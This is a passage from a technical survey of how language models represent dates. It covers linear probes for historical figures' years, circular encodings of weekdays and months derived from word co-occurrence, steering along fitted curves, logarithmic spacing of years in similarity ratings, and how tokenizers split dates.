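|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 535 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 455 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 240 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The match is close, so the low correlations give no reason to prefer an era code to a noisy timeline, but they don't establish a timeline either. Strict century labels should give a correlation near zero, but overlapping eras could give a small positive one. Someone who died in 1795 might be associated with both the Enlightenment and Napoleon, and someone who died in 1715 with only the Enlightenment. The formula also fits the word vectors as well as it fits the language models, so on this measure Llama-2-7B looks like a less noisy version of GloVe.

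In the early version of the study, the probes dated ancient people too late and modern people slightly too early. Barenholtz considers this consistent with era vocabulary, but a timeline would show the same pattern, because any regression on a noisy encoding pulls its predictions towards the average.

The assumption of equal noise for everyone is too simple. If the prediction errors were normally distributed with the spread that R² implies, Llama-2-7B's median error would be about 145 years. The actual median is 95 years, which means that the predictions are fairly accurate for many people and off by centuries for others. These large errors dominate a correlation calculated over the whole list, and could hide good ordering among the other people.

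### What the models share with word vectors

Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a person's century could predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. In Llama-2-7B the correlation within centuries was 0.13, almost the same as before. This makes it less likely that a finer ordering exists in another direction that the original probe missed because it mainly separated centuries. The same procedure did find finer structure for places, where the correlation for latitude within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55.

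He then removed the part of the remaining activations that GloVe vectors could predict. The correlation within centuries dropped from 0.13 to 0.03 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.09 to zero in Pythia-2.8B. Removing random directions that accounted for the same amount of variance had no effect. So most of the order that a linear probe finds within centuries overlaps with word associations.

This supports Barenholtz's point about where the information could come from, but doesn't settle what shape it takes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that word vectors can form a continuous curve when words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant times, so an encoding built entirely from word associations could still be a timeline. The phrase "world model" tends to merge two separate questions, whether the model has gone beyond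 the associations in its text and whether its dates are continuous.

### Removing centuries from the probe's training data

The two studies seem to disagree most about periods the probe was not trained on. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one century at a time, the average proximity error in Llama-2-7B rose only from 0.129 to 0.133. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of about equal size and left out one block at a time. With random splits of the same people, R² had been 0.78 for Llama-2-7B, 0.68 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.50 for GloVe and 0.43 for Word2Vec. With whole blocks left out, R² over all the held-out predictions together fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, and was negative for GloVe and Word2Vec.

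The median errors for each missing block, in years, help to explain the difference:

| Missing years of death | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC–1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| Random split, all years | 174 | 139 | 101 |

Llama-2-7B's errors are large for the two end blocks and close to normal for the middle ones. The probe can interpolate the middle blocks but has to extrapolate to the end ones. Two of Barenholtz's five blocks are at an end, compared with two of about thirty centuries in the original test. His blocks are also longer. The earliest spans more than 2,000 years, and the other four span over 200 each. A century is shorter than many of the probe's ordinary errors, so leaving one out should increase the error only slightly.

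The measures also treat large errors differently. R² squares errors in years, so placing ancient people five centuries too late can greatly lower the score for the whole list. Proximity error only counts how many other predictions are closer to the true date, and averaging it over centuries gives an ancient century with few people the same weight as a modern one with many. Both results can therefore be correct for the same model.

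How much order these results reveal depends on how they compare with an uninformed probe, which would guess the average year of its training data. When the block from 1386 to 1599 is missing, that average is around 1400, and guessing it would give a smaller median error than Llama-2-7B's 108 years, so the result for this block is only weak evidence of order. But for the block from 1600 to 1814, the uninformed guess would be off by roughly 350 years, while Llama-2-7B's median error is 97. The probe places people from two centuries missing from its training data about where they belong, which separate, unordered markers for each century cannot explain. GloVe's error of 183 years is also much smaller than that of the uninformed guess, so word associations contain some of this order as well.

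The results at the ends of the list fit a straight timeline less well. Even a perfectly straight timeline with σ = 240 would produce large errors there, because the probe pulls noisy readings towards its training average. For people who died after 1814, such a timeline should give a median error of roughly 170 years, while guessing the average would give about 600. The actual median error is 337 years, so the direction still carries some information about dates later than any the probe was trained on, but less than a straight timeline would. A curved timeline could produce this result, as could a set of overlapping eras in which modern people share few associations with earlier ones.

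### Evidence that would separate the two

Results from a narrower range of dates count against the simplest version of the era code, in which the model stores only the century. Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books all date from 1950 to 2020. If they were spread evenly over those years, a label for the century would explain about 61% of the variance in their dates, while the probe on Llama-2-7B explains 79%. If the model encoded the dates of works as noisily as it seems to encode the dates of people, with σ near 240 years, R² would be below 0.01. The model must therefore encode the dates of recent works far more precisely, perhaps in a different direction.

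Decade labels could still account for most of that score. Barenholtz's reanalysis of dates covers only the historical figures, so it doesn't show how much of the score static vectors would reproduce. The largest model he tested is Llama-2-7B, and he acknowledges that larger ones may encode more than a coarse sorting by era.

For historical figures, a better test would include only people whom the model dates well. A timeline with σ = 100 years should give a correlation within centuries of 0.28, and one with σ = 50 years should give 0.50. If the direction encoded only the century, the correlation should stay near zero however accurately the model identified the century. Researchers would have to choose the people without looking at the probe's errors, because choosing those with the smallest errors would guarantee a high correlation. They could instead choose by fame, or by whether the model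 gives the right year when asked.

Averaging the readings within each decade also reduces the noise. The list has up to 350 people per decade, and if their errors are independent with σ = 240, the average for a decade with that many people has an error of only about 13 years. A timeline would make these averages rise steadily from decade to decade, while an era code would produce steps, or plateaus joined by slopes where eras overlap.

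Barenholtz proposes tests in which an item's date conflicts with its associations. Theodor Mommsen, a historian of ancient Rome who died in 1903, would be a suitable case. If the encoding follows vocabulary alone, it should place him too early, and earlier than a contemporary who wrote about railways. A model that inferred his date from facts about his life should not make that error. A correct date for Mommsen alone would be weak evidence, since he also shares many associations with nineteenth-century Germany. The test would need many such people, and static vectors as a baseline.

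Interventions could show whether the model uses dates within an era. Heinzerling and Inui's edits moved the birth year the model gave for Karl Popper through several years of the twentieth century, which a switch between centuries would not do. But the year moved in uneven jumps, and some edits also affected other numbers. A stricter experiment would move Milton's activation gradually towards earlier dates while asking the model whether he died before Shakespeare. If the model uses a timeline, its answer should change when Milton's encoded date passes 1616, while both men's dates are still in the seventeenth century.

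## The shapes that years, months and weekdays form

A representation manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as a quantity varies. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines it using a continuous map φ that gives each value z of the quantity its own point φ(z). A range of years then forms a curve with two ends, which can bend through several dimensions, and the months of the year form a closed loop. For example, the activation for a particular film is the point for its date plus whatever else the model encodes about the film.

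### How a linear probe can read a curve

Suppose the years from 1900 to 2000 lie on a semicircle, and a linear probe has weights of 50 and 0 and a constant of 1950.

| Year | Point on the semicircle | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | (−1, 0) | 1900 |
| 1925 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1915 |
| 1950 | (0, 1) | 1950 |
| 1975 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1985 |
| 2000 | (1, 0) | 2000 |

The rank correlation is 1 and R² is 0.97, even though the years lie on a curve. Because of the curve, the second number is high for years near the middle of the century and low at both ends. No weighted sum could extract that pattern from a straight timeline.

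When months form a circle, no single weighted sum of the model's activations can rise all the way from January to December, because December is next to January. A probe can still recover the month from two weighted sums, one for each coordinate of the circle.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Most current work on these shapes began with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Many researchers had assumed that a model represents each concept along a single direction, but Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need at least two. They excluded pairs of independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, and sets of alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Neither rule excludes a circle. Its two coordinates depend on each other, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

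Engels and colleagues searched with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. An autoencoder that may use only a few directions at a time tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

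To find out whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so a circle can form without being of any use for this task.

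For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a circle to the activations, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a question about that day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

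A probe fitted to calendar questions might find a plane that matters only for those questions. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention in Mistral with the plane that the autoencoder had found in general text. In layer 8, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the original answer on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. The autoencoder's plane from layer 8 also worked in layer 6, where it gave a margin of 2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 had practically no effect there.

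These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add two days by moving two steps around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does the calculation some other way.

### Why twelve months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada and colleagues, derives the circle from how often words occur together. The derivation is for static word embeddings. Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P_i the overall probability of word i. The association between the two words is

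M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

M_ij is zero if words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Training gives each word i a vector w_i such that w_i · w_j is close to M_ij. One solution uses the eigenvectors of M, the patterns v for which Mv = λv. Since M_ij is the sum of λ_k v_k(i) v_k(j) over all k, the coordinates of word i are √λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i) and so on. The shape the words form therefore follows from the eigenvectors.

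We number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December and assume that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, going the shorter way round the year. January and March are then as closely associated as November and January. We write c(m) for the association at interval m. The 12 × 12 matrix of associations is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

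Take a wave that goes through k cycles a year, v(j) = cos(30° × kj), and multiply it by the matrix. Writing j as i − m and expanding the cosine gives

Σ_j c(i − j) cos(30° × kj) = cos(30° × ki) × Σ_m c(m) cos(30° × km)

The expansion also produces sine terms, but they cancel because c(m) = c(−m). Multiplying the wave by the matrix therefore gives the same wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue λ_k. The same argument works for sin(30° × kj), with the same eigenvalue.

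Suppose a month's association with itself is 1, and the association between two months halves with each month of distance, down to 1/64 at six months. These values are invented, but Karkada and colleagues found that the association declines roughly exponentially with distance in Wikipedia.

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 2.95 |
| 1 | cosine and sine | 1.98 |
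| 2 | cosine and sine | 0.98 |
| 3 | cosine and sine | 0.61 |
| 4 | cosine and sine | 0.42 |
| 5 | cosine and sine | 0.36 |
| 6 | cosine | 0.33 |

The constant pattern is the same for every month, so it disappears when we subtract the average month. The leading pair is then the cosine and sine that go once round the year. After scaling each eigenvector to length 1, the position of month j in that plane is

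√(λ₁/6) × (cos(30° × j), sin(30° × j))

The months lie on a circle with a radius of about 0.575. January is at (0.575, 0), April at (0, 0.575) and July at (−0.575, 0). February and December are equally far from January, at (0.498, 0.288) and (0.498, −0.288). These two dimensions account for 44% of the variance among the months, and the faster waves bend the loop in further dimensions.

Symmetry alone guarantees waves, but not which wave is strongest. The slowest wave is strongest because the association between months declines smoothly with the distance between them. If each month occurred mostly with the month half a year away, the waves with an even number of cycles per year would be strongest, and January and July would land on the same point.

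### Why years form an open curve

The association between years can also depend mainly on the interval between them, but the years from 1700 to 2020 do not form a loop, so the first and last have neighbours on only one side. If the association declines exponentially with the interval, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, apart from a constant, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the period or come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

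The table shows the two leading patterns for the years 1700 to 2020, before scaling. It uses the formulas of Karkada and colleagues with an invented rate of decline, in which the association falls to 37% over 160 years.

| Year | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| 1780 | −0.85 | −0.03 |
| 1860 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 1940 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| 2020 | 0.90 | −0.95 |

The patterns form an arch with its ends apart when plotted against each other. The first pattern mostly rises with the year but flattens towards the ends of the range. In this example it peaks around 1984 and then falls by about a tenth, so sorting years by it would put the most recent ones in the wrong order.

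A linear probe can correct this bend by adding the remaining components, which are faster waves, because enough waves of different frequencies add up to a straight ramp, as in a Fourier series. In Karkada and colleagues' idealised case, the share of variance that the probe misses shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. Probes on static vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 followed this rate. A bent component can put most dates in order while spacing them badly, which could also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed far fewer principal components for a good rank correlation than for a good R².

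Karkada and colleagues found curves resembling the predicted ones in Wikipedia embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the association between two years no longer depends only on the interval between them. The theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The theory still predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, but usually not their absolute size. For language models, which process context, the resemblance is evidence for the theory but doesn't prove it.

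### Erasing the associations between months

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, it should disappear when that information is removed. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set the 144 entries of M that link months with each other to zero, the value for chance co-occurrence. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, though they deleted no text.

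The months still formed a circle in the right order. The products of their vectors even came close to the original associations, which had not been used to build the embedding.

Karkada and colleagues attribute this to a latent variable, the time of year, which affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Suppose each word i has a season t_i at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

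P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year makes the association between any two words depend only on the difference between their seasons. The matrix for all seasonal words is then circulant, and its eigenvalues grow with the number of words.

With 1,200 words spread evenly over the year and the invented decline used above, the eigenvalue for the yearly wave would be about 187 and the next one about 87. Erasing the entries between twelve months could shift any eigenvalue by at most 2.95, too little to disturb the yearly wave much. The number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with enough dimensions could reproduce the erased entries, while vectors with fewer can reproduce only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary.

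A smaller test supports this explanation. With the entries between months still at zero, the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. A model can therefore learn the order of the months from text about snow and beaches, so the circle is weak evidence that the model has learned the calendar itself.

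### Comparing candidate shapes

A researcher who expects a circle may see one in an ambiguous plot of principal components. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead score several shapes on the same activations. Each shape specifies how far apart two items should be. For two dates that are a fraction δ of a year apart, the main candidates are:

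| Shape | Ideal distance | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) | almost 0 |
| Clusters | 0 for the same label, otherwise 1 | 1 |

Supervised multidimensional scaling finds a linear projection W, usually to three dimensions, in which the distances between activations x come as close as possible to the ideal distances d. The score is the stress on items left out of the fit:

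S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σd_ij²

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. The prompts describe three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and end with a question about which of them fits a description.

For calendar dates, the circle generally had the lowest stress in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the task was instead to say who was born in a given season, the activations at the prompt's last token fitted clusters best. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that models reshape the encoding to suit the task. The change to clusters supports this, but the circle does not, because it appeared when the task was to say who took a bus first. A line would suit that task better, since a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January. The circle probably reflects how the model encodes dates in general.

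Several shapes often had similar scores, and Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times to determine which shape scored best on each task. They suggest that models may hold more than one shape at once. The method ranks only the shapes that researchers propose.

They also tested whether Llama-3.2-3B uses the part of the activation that the projection picks out. Adding noise to as few as two of that part's dimensions, at the date in the first layer, lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the information there, but little evidence about the shape, because noise would lower accuracy just as much if the dates lay on a line.

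### The curve for release dates

Modell used his method, the Manifold Probe, to look for a curve in the dates that Llama-2-7B recalls for 29,503 songs, films and books from Gurnee and Tegmark's list.

Unlike an ordinary linear probe, the Manifold Probe also chooses its target. It finds a smooth function f of the date z, with weights w and a constant b, that minimises

Σ(f(z_i) − w · x_i − b)²

plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. The probe then finds another function, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression finds the direction u_k in which each function moves the activations, and the estimated curve is

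φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

In every layer, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, with nearly the same R² as an ordinary probe. The other functions describe how the curve bends. Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was close to zero over most of the period, and the rotated functions roughly separated the decades.

The separation is compatible with either an era code with one marker per decade or a smooth curve that bends through five dimensions. Such a curve also has directions in which one stretch of it stands out, and Modell chose the rotation to find such directions.

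To test whether the model uses the curve, he used prompts about the release dates of 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. For each target year z, he added 100 × φ(z) at the last token of the title, using a three-dimensional curve. He then measured the probability that the model gave a year within two years of the target. The interventions worked best in layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. By then the model has probably copied the date to later tokens, as Engels and colleagues found for weekdays.

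Modell says the interventions had some success, though the effect varied considerably with the target year. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model still answered with a year almost as often as it did without them. This causal evidence is broader than that from Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, which used a single neuron and three works. However, Modell did not compare the curve with a straight line, so the experiment does not show that the bends matter.

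### Steering along the curve and across it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made that comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages, but not calendar years. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

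Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between. Between Monday and Thursday, for example, probability moved to Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any of them. This is because a straight line from, say, January to July goes through the centre of the circle of months, where all twelve are equally close, so April is never the single closest month.

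Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's outputs strayed, over the whole path, from those it produces without intervention. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that produce it. The curve matched the resulting paths better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.75 compared with 0.32 for months. The search used only dimensions from the subspace in which they had fitted the curve, which may have improved the match.

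A bigger limitation is that layer 28 is late in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so the activation there largely encodes the answer the model is about to give. A path through the average activations for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday could produce those answers in order even if the model had not used a curve to work them out.

### The gaps between the weekdays

When Gupta and colleagues moved the intervention to layer 2 of the same model, the smooth transition turned into steps. Moving along the fitted curve hardly changed the output near each weekday but changed it quickly between weekdays. They also measured how strongly a small change to the layer-2 activation affects layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. Part of this pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words, but a weaker version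 remained after they removed those words from the calculation.

If points on the curve between two weekdays are meaningful, some inputs should produce activations there. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in Llama with clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

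In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. So the model encodes the time of day at the weekday token, but almost entirely outside the circle.

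Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between weekdays either. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre but stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's. In web text, the activations for each weekday were widely scattered, mostly because some contexts shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

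Weekdays are a poor case for a continuous curve, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because there are only seven of them. Release dates are a better case, since a model can be unsure whether a film came out in 1967 or 1969, and 1968 lies between them. Modell's experiment on release dates cannot rule out steps, because he steered only to whole years and averaged the results over many works. If the steps fell in different places for different works, averaging would have blurred them into a smooth change.

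## How written years are spaced, and what date formats change

When a year is written in the text, a language model has to interpret its digits but doesn't have to recall the year. The model may represent the gap between 1525 and 1625 as larger or smaller than the gap between 1925 and 2025, though both are 100 years, and the spacing may depend on how the date is written.

### Rating how similar two years are

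In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate the similarity of two years from 0 to 1. They covered every pair from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model, then repeated the task with "number" in place of "year". They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then compared the distances with three formulas.

The logarithmic distance depends on the ratio of the two numbers:

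d_log(i, j) = |log i − log j|

The reference distance uses how far each year is from a present year R, which they set to 2025:

d_ref(i, j) = |log|R − i| − log|R − j|| if both years are on the same side of R

d_ref(i, j) = log|R − i| + log|R − j| if they are on opposite sides

The third measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one year into the other.

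The logarithms come from the Weber–Fechner law of human perception, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. One extra candle is easier to notice next to two candles than next to a hundred. Li and colleagues propose that larger models treat distance from the present the same way, so that remote years seem closer together than years near the present.

With natural logarithms, the formulas give these distances:

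| Pair | Calendar | Logarithmic | Reference | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 and 1625 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1925 and 2025 | 100 | 0.051 | undefined | 2 |
| 1925 and 2024 | 99 | 0.050 | 4.61 | 3 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 20 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 1 |

The reference distance is undefined for 2025 because it would require taking the log of 0. If 2024 is used instead, the reference distance between 1925 and 2024 is about twenty times that between 1525 and 1625, while the logarithmic distance is slightly larger for the earlier pair. Edit distance also puts the later pair farther apart, so these pairs cannot show whether a model is judging years by their distance from the present or by how many digits match. Comparing 1999 with 2000 could, because their reference distance is only 0.04 but all four digits differ.

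The next table shows R² for each formula in eight of the larger models. Each cell gives the value for years, then for numbers.

| Model | Logarithmic | Reference | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 / 0.79 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.36 |
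| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.30 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.53 |

The logarithmic distance fitted best for numbers in nine of the twelve models, while the reference distance fitted best for years in six, sometimes by a small margin. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference point in time.

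The same results cast doubt on that conclusion. In eight of the twelve models, the reference distance fitted ratings of numbers better than ratings of years, even though numbers have no present. It overtook the logarithmic distance mainly because the logarithmic distance fitted much worse when the prompt said "year".

The formula can fit well even without any compression around the present. It adds the logarithms for two years on opposite sides of 2025 and subtracts them for two years on the same side, so the average distance is about 10.4 for opposite-side pairs and about 1 for the rest. Across all the years in the test, whether two years are on the same side of 2025 accounts by itself for about 94% of the variance in the reference distance. Whether they begin with the same digit accounts by itself for about 85%, since 475 of the 500 years before 2025 begin with 1 and all later ones begin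 with 2. A model that distinguished years only by their first digit would therefore score well on this measure.

Li and colleagues fixed R because they thought other properties of the years would distort a fitted value. They estimated the reference year separately, by finding where the models rated neighbouring years as least alike. Five models gave a fairly clear result: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These estimates are better evidence that recent years are special, and they do not depend on the formula. They do not show that a model treats any of these years as its present, which is measured separately.

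### Perceived time, matching digits or frequency

The similarity task comes from *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), which used it on the numbers 0 to 999. Averaged over six models, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. Matching digits also affected practical choices. On questions such as whether 685 or 791 parts per million is closer to 785, Llama-3.1-8B chose the answer with more matching digits 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

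The "number" condition in *The Other Mind* uses the same strings as the "year" condition, so the digits alone cannot explain why the ratings differ. But the wording can change how much the digits matter. When Marjieh and colleagues wrapped the numbers in "str()", which programmers use for text, the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 61% to 41% and the share explained by edit distance rose from 21% to 31%. Changing "number" to "year" had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-70B, where the logarithmic share fell from 71% to 49% and the edit-distance share rose from 36% to 44%, possibly because the model treats a year more like a label.

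Marjieh and colleagues put both distances into one regression. Li and colleagues fitted each distance separately, so their results do not show whether a reference year explains anything beyond what digits and ordinary magnitude explain.

Frequency is another candidate. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency fell roughly as n^(−0.77). If it fell exactly as 1/n, the numbers from n to 2n would together have about the same frequency for any n, because

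∫ (1/x) dx from n to 2n = log 2

An encoding that gives equal space to ranges of numbers that appear equally often would then be logarithmic. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was strongest, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distances between activations for numbers, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing.

The same reasoning could apply to years. If recent years appear in text more often and in more varied contexts, a model may learn to distinguish 2015 from 2016 more sharply than 1525 from 1526. Li and colleagues did not control for how often each year occurs, but they found that models rated future years as more alike than past ones, which their symmetrical formula does not predict. They suggest that a scarcity of text about years such as 2400 and 2500 would explain this.

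Li and colleagues looked for the source of the pattern in three embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. The reference distance best fitted the similarities between vectors in two of the models, with an R² of 0.64 in one, and edit distance fitted best in the third. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the training text already has a non-linear structure of time. But embedding models are also trained networks, with their own biases. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on lengths, weights, volumes and durations, and found that similarity depended heavily on shared characters. In two widely used models, 2.5 metres was closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. The study did not cover calendar years, but it makes embedding models a doubtful substitute for counting years in the training text.

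Cacioli's results suggest that logarithmic spacing alone is weak evidence of human-like time perception. Durations from one second to one year were also logarithmically spaced in Llama and Mistral models, but both models performed at chance when comparing durations. A follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), tested for another feature of human and animal perception, in which estimates of larger quantities are proportionally less precise. Instead, the models' activations varied slightly less from sentence to sentence for larger numbers, and this variation correlated with how common the number was, at about 0.84. The variation was estimated from only five sentences per number, but the pattern held in all three models. Frequency fits these results better than perception does, though neither study tested years.

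### Years inside ten models

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of the ten open models in their study, at the last token of the similarity prompt, to predict each of the three distances between the two years.

In the small Llama models, the probes mainly recovered the logarithmic distance. In Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, the reference distance became easier to recover in later layers, until the two scores were about equal. In the Qwen models, the score for the logarithmic distance rose first and the score for the reference distance rose later. The logarithmic score then fell sharply in the last layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as a progression from a year's numerical value to a more abstract orientation in time.

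That interpretation faces the same objection as the ratings, since a probe could score well on the reference distance by detecting whether both years begin with the same digit. The model also produces its rating at the last token, so late layers may reflect the answer it is about to give. The difference between the families could come from tokenization. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1925 becomes "192" and "5", while Qwen gives every digit its own token, which makes the first digit directly available. The families also differ in training data, and the study cannot separate these possible causes.

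Single neurons showed a related pattern. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of MLP neurons consistently responded more strongly to "Year:" than to "Number:" before the same digits. In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the reference year and rose on both sides. In the layer of Qwen2.5-72B that Li and colleagues chose for its best fit, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance for past years. They did not ablate the neurons, so this correlation does not show that the model uses them to compare years.

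### How a tokenizer breaks up a date

Splitting a year between tokens is a minor problem compared with what can happen to a full date. The tokenizers of many models cut 20250312, for 12 March 2025, into "202", "503" and "12". The middle token joins the last digit of the year to the month. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared how different tokenizers split 10271606, for 27 October 1606:

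| Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| Qwen and Gemma | 1, 0, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 6 |

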